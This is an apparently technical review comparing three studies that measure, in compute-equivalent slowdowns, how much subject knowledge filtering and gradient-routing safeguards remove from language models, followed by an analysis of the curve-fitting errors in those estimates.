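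### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues also measured what they call leakage, which compares models by data instead of compute. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) contains an earlier version of the idea. It measures how much a model's earlier training on ordinary language helps with a new kind of text by calculating how much additional data a model of the same size would need to reach the same loss from scratch.

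Leakage applies this to forget-domain text that nobody labeled. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. SGTM sends the labeled Spanish to a set of parameters that the researchers later delete, but some of what the model learns from unlabeled Spanish can end up in the parameters they keep. To measure how much, they:

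- trained a series of ordinary models on all the English text and increasing amounts of Spanish,
- plotted each model's loss on Spanish against the number of Spanish tokens it had seen,
- found the number of tokens at which an ordinary model would have the same loss as the SGTM model after deletion, and
- divided that number by the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the Spanish capability was removed, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more.

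The figure may slightly overstate how much the model learned from the unlabeled text. In this experiment, the labeled Spanish could still change the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), which the researchers did not delete. The leakage figure therefore also includes anything the model retained through its embeddings.

Leakage and the compute ratio use different comparison models, so a leakage of 0.7% does not mean a compute ratio of 0.007. The models used to measure leakage all see the full English data and differ only in how much Spanish they get, so their general ability stays about the same. The ordinary model used to find the matched baseline compute gets less training of every kind, so it is worse at everything.

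Leakage also can't rank filters. A filtered model learns from every forget-domain token that the filter misses, just as an ordinary model would, so its leakage is 1 by definition. Leakage is 1 whether the filter misses half the Spanish or 1% of it, even though the model trained with the second filter would know much less Spanish and have a much larger slowdown.

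## Published measurements of removal in compute

Between December 2025 and July 2026, three studies converted loss into compute to measure how much knowledge of a subject a safeguard had removed. Their slowdowns range from less than 2× to more than 7,000×. The studies differ in the subject, the amount of training text about it, the size of the models and the method for finding the matched baseline compute, so the slowdowns are hard to interpret without knowing how each study was designed.

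### Biology removed from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tested whether SGTM, their form of gradient routing, could remove a subject better than filtering when the labels are unreliable. They used Wikipedia, where the labels are unreliable in a realistic way. Wikipedia's own classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers kept only the highest-scoring topic, so an article about a drug or a river can contain some biology without being labeled as biology. Articles labeled as biology contained 3.7% of the tokens.

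They compared four models, each with 254 million parameters:

- a baseline trained on all the articles,
- a model trained without the biology articles (the weak filter),
- a model trained without biology, medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment (the strict filter), and
- an SGTM model, trained on all the articles but with a small part of each layer reserved for biology.

The reserved part was 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Training on biology articles changed only this part. SGTM switched the reserved part off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. It treated the remaining articles as unlabeled and trained the whole model on them as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

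The reference curve comes from ordinary models with 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters, trained at about 20 tokens per parameter. Each model's loss was measured on three sets of test articles: biology, the adjacent subjects that the strict filter also removes, and general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society). A separate power law fitted to the losses on each set gives the matched baseline compute of each safeguarded model.

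Deleting part of a network can leave some tokens with extremely low probabilities, which raises the average loss even if the model has lost little knowledge. To correct for this, the researchers fitted one adjustment per token in the vocabulary, using text from both the forget and retain domains, then measured the loss with these adjustments applied. They averaged the losses over three training runs.

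The compute penalties were:

| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% or 6% |

The paper reports SGTM's effect on general knowledge as both a compute penalty and a slowdown. On biology, the penalties correspond to slowdowns of about 20×, 25× and 100×. The 100× figure is the least certain because a 99% penalty lies beyond the measured curve, whose smallest baseline used nearly 2% of the largest one's compute.

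Removing three more subjects with the strict filter raised the slowdown on biology only from 20 to 25. It also reduced the model's ability in the adjacent subjects to that of a baseline trained with a third of the compute. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the adjacent subjects. The choice between SGTM and the weak filter is less clear. SGTM's slowdown on biology was five times as large, but it reduced the model's ability much more in medicine, chemistry and the environment, and a little in everything else.

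A high average loss could come from a few biology words that the model predicts extremely poorly. Shilov and colleagues checked this by plotting the loss on each token. SGTM had moderately raised the loss on many biology tokens, which is what broad removal of knowledge would produce. They also repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare, and SGTM again gave a better trade-off between the forget and retain domains than either filter. They reported the results of this second experiment only as loss.

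The researchers caution against concluding from the filters' penalties of 95% and 96% that ordinary filtering is good enough, because frontier models learn so efficiently that they might pick up a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

#### Where SGTM's 99% comes from

Part of the 99% penalty comes from the training method, before the reserved part is deleted. Shilov and colleagues also measured the SGTM model before deletion, when a developer might want to offer it to trusted users, and found an 85% penalty on biology. Biology articles could change only a small part of the network, so the model never learned the subject well. The training method lowered the compute ratio from 1 to 0.15, and deletion lowered it further to about 0.01.

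A looser version of SGTM reserved 256 neurons in each layer and let biology articles also change the token embeddings and the output weights of the neuron layers. Its penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% afterward. This made the full model far more useful than in the stricter version, but reduced the public version's slowdown from a factor of about 100 to about 8.

The way gradient routing is implemented also affects how well the model learns retained subjects. On Wikipedia, the original recipe from Cloud and colleagues gave about the same trade-off between biology and other text as the weak filter, but the model learned far more slowly. Its final losses on both biology and other subjects were about the same as the weak-filter model's losses 20% of the way through training. The original recipe blocks gradients as they travel backward through the network, which also disturbs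 the training of earlier layers. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

### Medicine removed one token at a time

Rathi and Radford measured the much larger slowdowns. They asked whether filtering single tokens works better than filtering whole documents, and whether the answer changes as models grow. Their experiment needed a label for every token in a large body of web text.

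The researchers got the labels from a sparse autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. Other language models described each feature and classified it as medical or not. After the researchers discarded features with poor descriptions, 600 medical features remained. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly. It also counted if it was next to a medical token and at least one of the features responded to it at all. This second rule picks up whole phrases, including ordinary words that are part of a medical instruction.

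Running a model with nine billion parameters over all the training text would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labeled a sample this way and used it to train a classifier with 224 million parameters. This classifier labels each token using the text on both sides of it, and it reached an F1 score of 0.894 on educational web pages. Their document classifier scored 0.941, but on the easier task of labeling whole documents.

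The definition of medicine is based mainly on the topics in the medical exams used. It includes clinical practice, drugs, human physiology, virology and neurology, but leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and wellness.

Medical text was scattered through the training data. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical, so document filtering discards about as much non-medical text as medical text.

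To compare the two approaches fairly, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data filtered at many levels of strictness, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology. A developer can therefore use token filtering to remove the same amount of medical knowledge while preserving more knowledge of biology.

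#### Reading compute off the baseline

For the main measurement, Rathi and Radford trained a baseline series and three filtered series (document filtering, loss masking and token removal) at six sizes, with 61 million, 113 million, 224 million, 521 million, 1 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. They plotted the baseline's loss against compute on log-log axes and joined neighboring points with straight lines, rather than fitting a single power law.

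An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that the baseline's medical loss is 3.00 with 113 million parameters and 2.80 with 224 million, and that a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters has a loss of 2.90. By the usual approximation, the two baselines took about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and 6.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On the logarithmic scale, 2.90 is 49% of the way from 3.00 to 2.80, so the matched baseline compute is 49% of the way between the two amounts of compute on the same kind of scale:

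M ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ × (6.0 / 1.5)^0.49 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The filtered model took about 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the slowdown would be about 130.

In the experiment, the largest models had a slowdown of about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters. The token-removal model matched an ordinary model with about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any in the baseline series, so the 7,000-fold figure relies on extrapolation.

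Both kinds of token filtering beat document filtering at every size. Even if the true figure for token removal were several times lower than 7,000, it would still be far above 30.

#### Classifier errors and late filtering

A slowdown of 7,000 also depends on a good classifier. Rathi and Radford's classifier disagreed with the labels from the sparse autoencoder on about 11% of tokens. To see how much worse labels would hurt, the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new series of models with up to 521 million parameters. If r is the share of decisions flipped, the new error rate is

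1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r.

Flipping one decision in ten, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%.

The slowdown fell as a power law in the error rate, so the first few extra errors reduced it most, and further errors made little difference once the error rate was high. This suggests that a classifier better than the paper's could produce a considerably larger slowdown, and that a developer with a slightly worse one should expect a much smaller slowdown. But random errors only roughly model real ones. A real classifier tends to make the same mistake repeatedly, so it might miss one branch of medicine almost entirely while catching the rest.

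A developer with a poor classifier can partly compensate by making it stricter, so that it misses less medical text but discards more of everything else. In model series with up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss on other text as the models grew, because a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only some of the rest, and a larger model can learn the other subjects from what remains. At any given size, though, the strictest filters noticeably harmed performance on the retain domain.

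The token classifier can learn from fairly crude labels. Rathi and Radford trained versions of it on labels for whole sentences or whole documents, giving each token the label of the text around it. These versions filtered slightly less well than the classifier trained on token labels, and the gap grew with model size. Being able to use crude labels matters for subjects more dangerous than medicine, where a sparse autoencoder may have too few relevant features to label tokens accurately.

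Timing had a larger effect. Because the full training data can be enormous, a developer might prefer to filter only the later stages. The researchers tested this in model series with up to 521 million parameters by switching on loss masking at different points in training. Waiting until 40% of training was over made filtering roughly ten times less effective. By then the model has already learned a good deal of medicine, and stopping the medical training signal doesn't erase that knowledge.

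### Four subjects in deletable modules

Roland and colleagues instead wanted to replace several filtered models with a single training run, so they mainly asked how closely GRAM, their method of deletable modules, could match filtering. In their main experiment, they trained 800-million-parameter models on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the data. Lisp stood in for specialized code, such as a company's private software.

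Much of the text on the other three subjects came from research papers, which have their own style and layout. A model that had never seen a research paper would predict virology papers badly even if it knew some virology. The researchers therefore added papers on other topics to the general data and processed them the same way, so the measurement would mostly reflect knowledge of the subject.

Each module had a tenth as many neurons per layer as the main network and about 49 million parameters. Text on a sensitive subject always updated the module for that subject and updated the general parameters half the time. GRAM's training sampled text on these subjects three or four times as often as an ordinary training run would. To compensate for the extra parameters, the researchers shortened GRAM's training so that its total compute equaled the baseline's.

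#### Using the baseline's learning curve

Roland and colleagues did not need a series of smaller baselines. During the baseline's training, they measured its loss on each subject about 100 times and fitted a curve to the results,

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−a),

where s is the number of training steps so far and A, s₀ and a are constants. Every step of a model of fixed size takes the same compute, so steps can stand in for compute. Turning the formula around gives the step at which the baseline had any given loss ℓ:

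s = (A / ℓ)^(1/a) − s₀.

The compute ratio is this step for the safeguarded model divided by the corresponding step for the finished baseline. The researchers also apply the formula to the baseline's final loss, so that an error in the fit affects both numbers and partly cancels. Because the curve has no floor, a model that does better than the finished baseline gets a ratio above 1.

Each subject's curve pools measurements from three training runs of the baseline. The error bars show how much a method's results vary between training runs, but don't include uncertainty in the curve.

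#### Results with full labels

The comparison covered five versions of the model, one with only general knowledge and four that each had one sensitive subject added. Averaged over the five versions at 800 million parameters, GRAM and LoRA both had about the same compute ratios as filtering on general text, retained subjects and forgotten subjects. LoRA adds a small set of weights for each subject to a finished model and trains only those weights. Filtering's ratio on general text was 0.99.

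Roland and colleagues plot the ratios for forgotten subjects at this size but give numbers only for related experiments. In single runs at 200 million parameters, the ratio on forgotten subjects was about 0.7 for GRAM and 0.61 for LoRA, which correspond to slowdowns by factors of 1.4 and 1.6. Their conference abstract describes an earlier, mixture-of-experts version of the method and reports "30% compute efficiency" on forgotten subjects. If that is the same ratio, the slowdown was a factor of a little over 3.

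These effects are small compared with a 7,000-fold slowdown, but the comparison with filtering shows that GRAM is not the cause. A model that had never seen the sensitive datasets did about as well on them, because it could still learn a lot about such text from web pages, code and other papers.

The same pattern is clearer in a smaller experiment, for which the paper prints every figure. Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on two million simple children's stories, labeled with 48 topics, and removed up to four topics, including alien encounters and stories about a deadline. The average compute ratios were:

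| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Leaving every story about aliens out of the training data does little harm to a model's ability to predict one, since most sentences in such a story could appear in any children's story. DEMix, an older method that gives each subject its own module but has no large shared one, has by far the lowest ratio on forgotten topics. It also has the lowest ratio on everything else, so it learned poorly overall and did not selectively remove the forgotten topics.

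In the story experiments, improving removal also slowed general learning. GRAM has a setting for how often text on a sensitive subject may update the general parameters. When Roland and colleagues moved it from never to always, the ratio on forgotten topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89, and the ratio on general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Developers can choose a setting between these two, but the tradeoff remains.

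At 800 million parameters, the researchers also increased one module's contribution at a time from zero to full strength. The compute ratio on that module's subject rose smoothly to about 1 (0.98 for virology), while the ratio on general text hardly changed. Turning on all four modules together did not change virology performance. With LoRA, turning on all four sets of added weights made the model worse at every subject.

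#### Results with half the labels

Filtering works best when every label is correct, as in the experiments described so far. In another experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and hid the labels on half the training data. The filter treated unlabeled text as general text, so the filtered model trained on about half of the virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp text. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabeled text, without restricting which parameters the corrections changed.

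On the forgotten subjects, the filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.85 and GRAM had 0.60. LoRA, which also treated unlabeled text as general, had 0.85. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The ratios of 0.85 and 0.60 on the forgotten subjects correspond to slowdowns of about 1.2 and 1.7 times. The difference between them is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01 in the ratio.

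GRAM's advantage presumably comes from absorption, meaning that unlabeled virology text mostly changes the virology module. Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of this in models they trained on English and Spanish stories, where unlabeled Spanish text mainly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish. They also varied the share of Spanish text that the classifier caught. When it missed some, SGTM nearly always removed more Spanish than filtering did, and its advantage was particularly large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%.

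The half-labeled result has two qualifications. Roland and colleagues had to redesign GRAM to get good performance, shrinking each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary layer. They also hid the labels at random, so the labeled virology text resembled the unlabeled virology text. In their blog summary, they list non-random labeling errors as an open question. If a classifier consistently misses one kind of virology, the module may have no related examples to start from.

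### Removal strengthens with scale

In every measurement that covers a range of model sizes, the safeguard removes more from larger models, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Rathi and Radford found this for document filtering and both kinds of token filtering, across a nearly 900-fold range of compute. Roland and colleagues extended the range to about 10,000-fold, using models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute ratio on forgotten subjects fell with size for filtering, GRAM and LoRA, while the ratio on general text stayed close to 1. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's across the range.

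All the models in this comparison kept virology, so the trend covers only cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Roland and colleagues write in their blog summary that larger models fall further behind on virology when it is removed, but that claim doesn't match the paper's design.

The two largest sizes, 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, had only one training run each. At 5 billion, the researchers also changed how they combined corrections from different kinds of text before each update. This change made GRAM's result on virology look too good. It probably had little effect on the results for the forgotten subjects, because the old and new procedures gave GRAM ratios of 0.70 and 0.69 on those subjects in a test at 200 million parameters.

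Shilov and colleagues measured compute penalties at only one model size, so their biology result can't show whether the penalty changes with size. They also measured leakage on Spanish, which was lower for larger models.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* provides further support from a different kind of model. It compares models trained with and without viral proteins at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. It measures the effect of filtering as a gap in performance, which does not depend on a fitted compute curve. The gap in loss on viral proteins grew with each increase in size, while the filtered models' loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models'.

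The study also tested how well the models predict the effects of mutations, by correlating their rankings with laboratory measurements. Going from the smallest to the largest model raised the correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. The filtered models got about 36% of the unfiltered models' gain on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, they got 99% of it. A smaller scaling exponent on the forget domain would produce this pattern.

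In the protein models, the effect of filtering was concentrated in one virus family. Among families with enough test sequences, retroviruses, which include HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss in the largest filtered model. The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses best. A filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, so its effect is largest where unfiltered models learn most. The protein models all trained on about 315 billion tokens, so their trend reflects model size alone, whereas the larger language models also trained on more data.

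Larger filtered models can still know more about the removed subjects than smaller ones, even as the slowdown grows. Roland and colleagues note that their bigger models were still better at these subjects in absolute terms. If a developer trains a filtered model with 100 times the compute and the slowdown becomes ten times larger, the compute an unfiltered model would need to match it still rises tenfold. The filtered model therefore improves on the removed subject, but more slowly than an unfiltered one.

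The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from material a user supplies, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Their own filters missed some medical text but still became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, which is some evidence against an early reversal. The models with 5 billion parameters provide less evidence about this danger, because Roland and colleagues removed whole datasets whose labels they already knew instead of using a classifier to find the text.

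The table lists the printed results for the forget domain, converted to slowdowns where the study used another form.

| Study | Method | Subject removed | Share of training data | Parameters | Reference curve | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Weak filter | Biology | 3.7% of tokens | 254 million | Power law through four finished baselines | 20 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Strict filter | Biology | 3.7% of tokens, plus adjacent subjects | 254 million | Same | 25 |
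| Shilov and colleagues | SGTM | Biology | 3.7% of tokens | 254 million | Same | 100 |
| Rathi and Radford | Document filtering | Medicine | 18% of documents flagged | 1.8 billion | Straight lines between finished baselines on a log-log plot | About 30 |
| Rathi and Radford | Token removal | Medicine | Medical tokens in about 77% of documents | 1.8 billion | Same | Over 7,000 |
| Roland and colleagues | GRAM, all labels | Average over forgotten subjects | 0.25% of tokens each | 200 million | Learning curve of a baseline of the same size | 1.4 |
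| Roland and colleagues | GRAM, half the labels | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | 0.25% of tokens each | 400 million | Same | 1.7 |
| Roland and colleagues | Filtering, half the labels | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp | 0.25% of tokens each | 400 million | Same | 1.2 |

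## Curve-fitting assumptions and the size of the error

Each of the three studies inferred the slowdown by measuring losses and converting them to compute with a curve fitted to ordinary models. The result therefore depends on the shape of the curve, the range of the measured points, and which models those points come from. These choices hardly affect a slowdown of 1.4×, but they can change a slowdown in the thousands by a factor of ten or more.

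### The loss floor

A simple power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, and adding a loss floor bends it. The curve flattens on the right, as the loss nears the floor, and is steeper on the left. Safeguarded models have high losses, so their matched baseline compute lies on the left. If a straight line and a curve with a floor agree at the end of the baseline run, the curve rises faster to the left of that point and reaches a given high loss at a larger compute. The curve therefore gives a smaller slowdown.

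Suppose that a baseline finishes training with a loss of 2.5 and a local slope of 0.05, so that 1% more compute would lower the loss by 0.05%. A safeguarded model has a loss of 4.0. If the baseline's curve has no floor,

slowdown = (4.0 / 2.5)^(1/0.05) = 1.6^20 ≈ 12,000.

If the curve has a floor of 1.7, only the 0.8 nats above the floor respond to compute. To produce the same local slope, that part of the loss needs an exponent of 0.05 × 2.5 / 0.8, or about 0.156, which gives

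slowdown = ((4.0 − 1.7) / (2.5 − 1.7))^(1/0.156) ≈ 2.875^6.4 ≈ 860.

The two curves agree closely for weak safeguards and separate as the safeguarded loss rises:

| Safeguarded loss | Slowdown without a floor | Slowdown with a floor of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 3.0 | 38 | 22 |
| 3.5 | 840 | 180 |
| 4.0 | 12,000 | 860 |

The numbers are invented, but the slope is realistic. The Chinchilla formula gives a local slope of about 0.051 for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

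Researchers could fit the floor along with the other constants, but training runs rarely determine it well. The Chinchilla team's constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to four decimal places in comments in the paper's source file, put the floor at 1.69. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit put it at 1.82 and raised B, the constant in the training-data term, from 411 to 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. Both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.53 for the model with one billion parameters, because the changes offset each other, but the two sets disagree further from the data. If a safeguarded model of that size had a loss of 5.0, the original constants would give a slowdown of about 7,100 and the refitted ones about 4,400.

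Roland and colleagues leave out the floor so that every positive loss corresponds to some amount of compute. A model that does better than the finished baseline then always gets a finite compute ratio above 1, whereas a loss below a fitted floor would have no compute equivalent. This reason is practical and doesn't show that virology papers have no floor. Leaving it out has little effect on their results because their ratios are close to 1. In the example above, a loss that gives a slowdown of 1.43 without a floor gives 1.42 with one.

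### Beyond the smallest baseline

Rathi and Radford avoid most of the problem by joining neighboring baselines with straight lines. Each line has its own slope, so together they follow any bend in the curve. The floor matters only when a safeguarded model does worse than the smallest baseline.

The token-removal result is such a case, since its 22-million-parameter equivalent is smaller than any baseline in the series. The baselines range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, a factor of about 890 in compute, so they can establish a slowdown of more than 890. The remaining factor of 8 in the 7,000-fold slowdown comes from extending the fitted line below the smallest baseline.

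If the curve keeps getting steeper below 61 million parameters, the extended line overstates the slowdown. As a rough estimate, if medical loss followed the Chinchilla formula, extending the line through the two smallest baselines would give a slowdown of 7,000 when the correct figure was about 5,600. This error is much smaller than the one in the invented example because the straight line covers only the last factor of 8 instead of the whole distance.

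The 7,000 figure is best treated as an extrapolation, because the paper describes its series of models as starting at 61 million parameters, and a 22-million-parameter equivalent falls below that. The list of settings for the fine-tuning attacks also starts at 61 million. The paper's list of model configurations does include a 13-million-parameter model, which would make extrapolation unnecessary if it were on the baseline curve. But the paper mentions that size only as the basis for a deliberately weak classifier, and the model trained on four times the compute-optimal amount of text, so it would not belong on a compute-optimal curve anyway.

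In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the smallest of the four baselines used about 1.8% of the full compute and the next smallest about 6.4%. The filters' penalties of 95% and 96% correspond to 5% and 4% of full compute, between those two baselines. SGTM's 99% penalty corresponds to 1%, a little more than half the compute of the smallest baseline.

Shilov and colleagues also fitted a single power law with no floor, which is a straight line on a log-log plot and can't bend to follow the points. One can estimate the resulting error by generating losses for the same four model sizes from the Chinchilla formula and fitting a line to them in the same way. For a model whose true slowdown is 100, the line gives about 120. This error is smaller than the one from rounding the penalty to a whole percentage.

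### Finished models and checkpoints

Shilov and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, took their baseline points from separate models, each trained to completion with about 20 tokens per parameter. Roland and colleagues instead measured one model at checkpoints partway through its training. This takes almost no extra compute, but the points form a different curve from those of separately trained models.

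Model size is one source of error when checkpoints stand in for smaller finished models. With 1% of the compute of an 800-million-parameter run, a developer could train a model with 80 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens. At the same compute, the checkpoint from the larger run has 800 million parameters but has seen only 160 million tokens. It is far too large for so little text, so its loss is higher than the small finished model's. As compute decreases, loss therefore rises faster on the checkpoint curve, which reaches a safeguarded model's loss at a higher compute and makes the slowdown look smaller.

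The Chinchilla formula can show the size of the effect because it gives a loss for any combination of model size and data. The table applies it to an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens. Each row gives the slowdowns calculated from the two kinds of curve for the same safeguarded loss.

| Slowdown from finished compute-optimal models | Slowdown from checkpoints of one run |
|---|---|
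| 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 7,000 | 600 |

The last row is only a rough guide, since the formula is less accurate for a large model with very little data. But a slowdown measured with checkpoints could clearly be several times smaller than one measured with finished models, even with the same safeguard and subject. The difference is negligible for the compute ratios around 0.7 that Roland and colleagues report.

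The other reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. This rate usually falls at the end of training, and the loss drops as the model settles. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, the learning rate rises over the first 2% of steps, stays constant, and falls over the last 10%. About 90 of the 100 baseline measurements therefore come from checkpoints before the learning rate falls. Each of these checkpoints has a higher loss than a model would have after a complete run of the same length, a problem that also affected the 2020 scaling laws.

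The safeguarded model has finished its training, so matching it to unfinished checkpoints would credit it with too much compute. Roland and colleagues reduce this bias by putting the baseline's final loss through the same fitted curve. Suppose that the fall in the learning rate multiplies every model's loss by some factor q. If the offset s₀ in their curve is small, the compute ratio is approximately

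(q × baseline loss / (q × safeguarded loss))^(1/a),

and q cancels. It cancels completely only if the fall helps both models equally. If it lowered the baseline's virology loss by 4% and the filtered model's by 3%, an exponent of 0.1 would make the ratio about 10% too low.

Checkpoints are also a poor basis for measuring strong safeguards. Roland and colleagues spaced their measurements evenly over the run, so only about ten come from the first tenth of training and about one from the first hundredth. An estimated slowdown of 100 would depend on that one point and the shape of the fitted curve.

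### Correcting the output before reading the loss

All of these conversions assume that a high loss reflects missing knowledge. But a model that has lost part of its network can give a few tokens extremely low probabilities, and these tokens can dominate the average loss because the loss on a single token has no upper limit.

Suppose deletion leaves 1% of the tokens in a text with a probability of one in a billion instead of one in a thousand. The loss on each of these tokens is then 20.7 nats instead of 6.9, which raises the average loss by 0.14. If the average was 3.0 before this rise, a baseline curve with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor would give a slowdown 2.5 times as large, even though the model would predict the other 99% of tokens equally well in both cases.

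Shilov and colleagues choose their correction, one adjustment for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, to minimize

forget-domain loss + 100 × retain-domain loss.

The factor of 100 stops the correction from improving the forget-domain loss at the expense of everything else. Each adjustment is the same in every context, so it can change how often the model predicts a biology term overall, but not which contexts it predicts the term in. The correction therefore removes errors in overall frequency but doesn't restore most of the missing knowledge.

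The correction uses forget-domain text, so it gives the model a little information about how often biology words occur, which a filtered model might otherwise lack. Shilov and colleagues apply the correction to the filtered models as well, which keeps the comparison fair and makes the slowdown estimates somewhat conservative. The baselines on the reference curve need the same correction, or the conversion will compare corrected losses with uncorrected ones.

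The researchers left out the correction when they measured leakage, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple. Artificially high losses would make a model seem to have learned from fewer Spanish tokens than it did, so the reported leakage of 0.5% to 2% could be somewhat too low.

GRAM probably needs less correction than SGTM. In the main GRAM experiment, four-fifths of the batches of general text ran with every module switched off, so much of the network's training was without them. SGTM switched off its biology part for only a tenth of the other articles.

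Raw loss can be misleading for unlearned models. After RMU, Rathi and Radford's largest model had a loss of about 10.7 on medical text, around three times that of the token-removal model. Assigning equal probability to each of the tokenizer's roughly 100,000 tokens would give 11.5. On any reference curve, a loss of 10.7 would convert to almost no training, but a few steps of fine-tuning removed much of the excess. A slowdown calculated from that loss would have measured how badly RMU had disrupted the model's output rather than how much medical knowledge the model had lost.

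### From an error in loss to an error in compute

On a power law without a floor, the logarithm of compute is the logarithm of loss divided by −a, plus a constant. A small error in the loss therefore becomes a larger error in compute:

relative error in compute ≈ relative error in loss / a.

Dividing a 1% error in the loss by an exponent of 0.05 gives an error of about 20% in compute. If the curve has a floor, the divisor is the local slope instead of the exponent.

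This kind of error does not grow with the slowdown. If the loss of a safeguarded model is uncertain by 1%, its slowdown is uncertain by about 20%, whether the slowdown is 3 or 7,000. An error in the exponent behaves differently. If L_f is the safeguarded model's loss and L_b the baseline's, the slowdown is

(L_f / L_b)^(1/a).

Raising the exponent by 10% raises the slowdown to the power 1/1.1, and lowering it by 10% raises the slowdown to the power 1/0.9. This has little effect on a small slowdown and a very large effect on a big one:

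| Slowdown | If the true exponent is 10% higher | If the true exponent is 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 22 | 44 |
| 100 | 66 | 167 |
| 7,000 | 3,100 | 18,700 |

The table applies one exponent to the whole distance from the finished baseline to the matched compute. Rathi and Radford's method narrows the range, because a single slope covers only the part beyond their smallest baseline. A 10% error in that slope would turn 7,000 into anything from 5,800 to 8,800. However, joining the points does not average out noise, so an unlucky training run at 61 million or 113 million parameters would shift the end of the line and change its slope.

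#### How well fitting determines an exponent

Work on scaling laws suggests that an error of 10% is not especially pessimistic. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual way to fit the Chinchilla formula, which has five constants. The method measures each prediction error as a difference between logarithms and uses a penalty that keeps a few bad runs from dominating the fit. It then searches for the best constants from a grid of starting points and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* reports that the original grid has 4,500 starting points. The method needs this many because a search can stop at constants that fit better than nearby values but are not the best overall.

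Even a careful search sometimes finds a bad fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted simulated training runs that had known exponents and random noise added to their losses. The best-known version of the procedure, which uses a grid of starting points, still had a worst-case error of 44% in one exponent. The noise was fairly heavy (standard deviation 0.05 to 0.2), and most fits were far more accurate than the worst. But the paper points out that researchers usually run a scaling study only once, so they can't tell if theirs is one of the bad fits.

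The uncertainty is often estimated with the bootstrap. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and repeated this many times to see how much the constants varied. The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the Chinchilla data from the published figure and computed a confidence interval for the exponent that describes how fast model size should grow with compute. The interval was about 0.045 wide, over forty times as wide as the one the Chinchilla team reported. The paper reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the constants of the original fit, which saves time but keeps the search from moving far.

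These exponents govern how to divide compute between model size and data, so their errors give a sense of scale but don't carry over directly to the exponent that converts loss to compute. Even with 240 training runs, the interval was 0.045 wide around 0.5, or about 4.5% either way. Shilov and colleagues had only four baselines, and Rathi and Radford had six.

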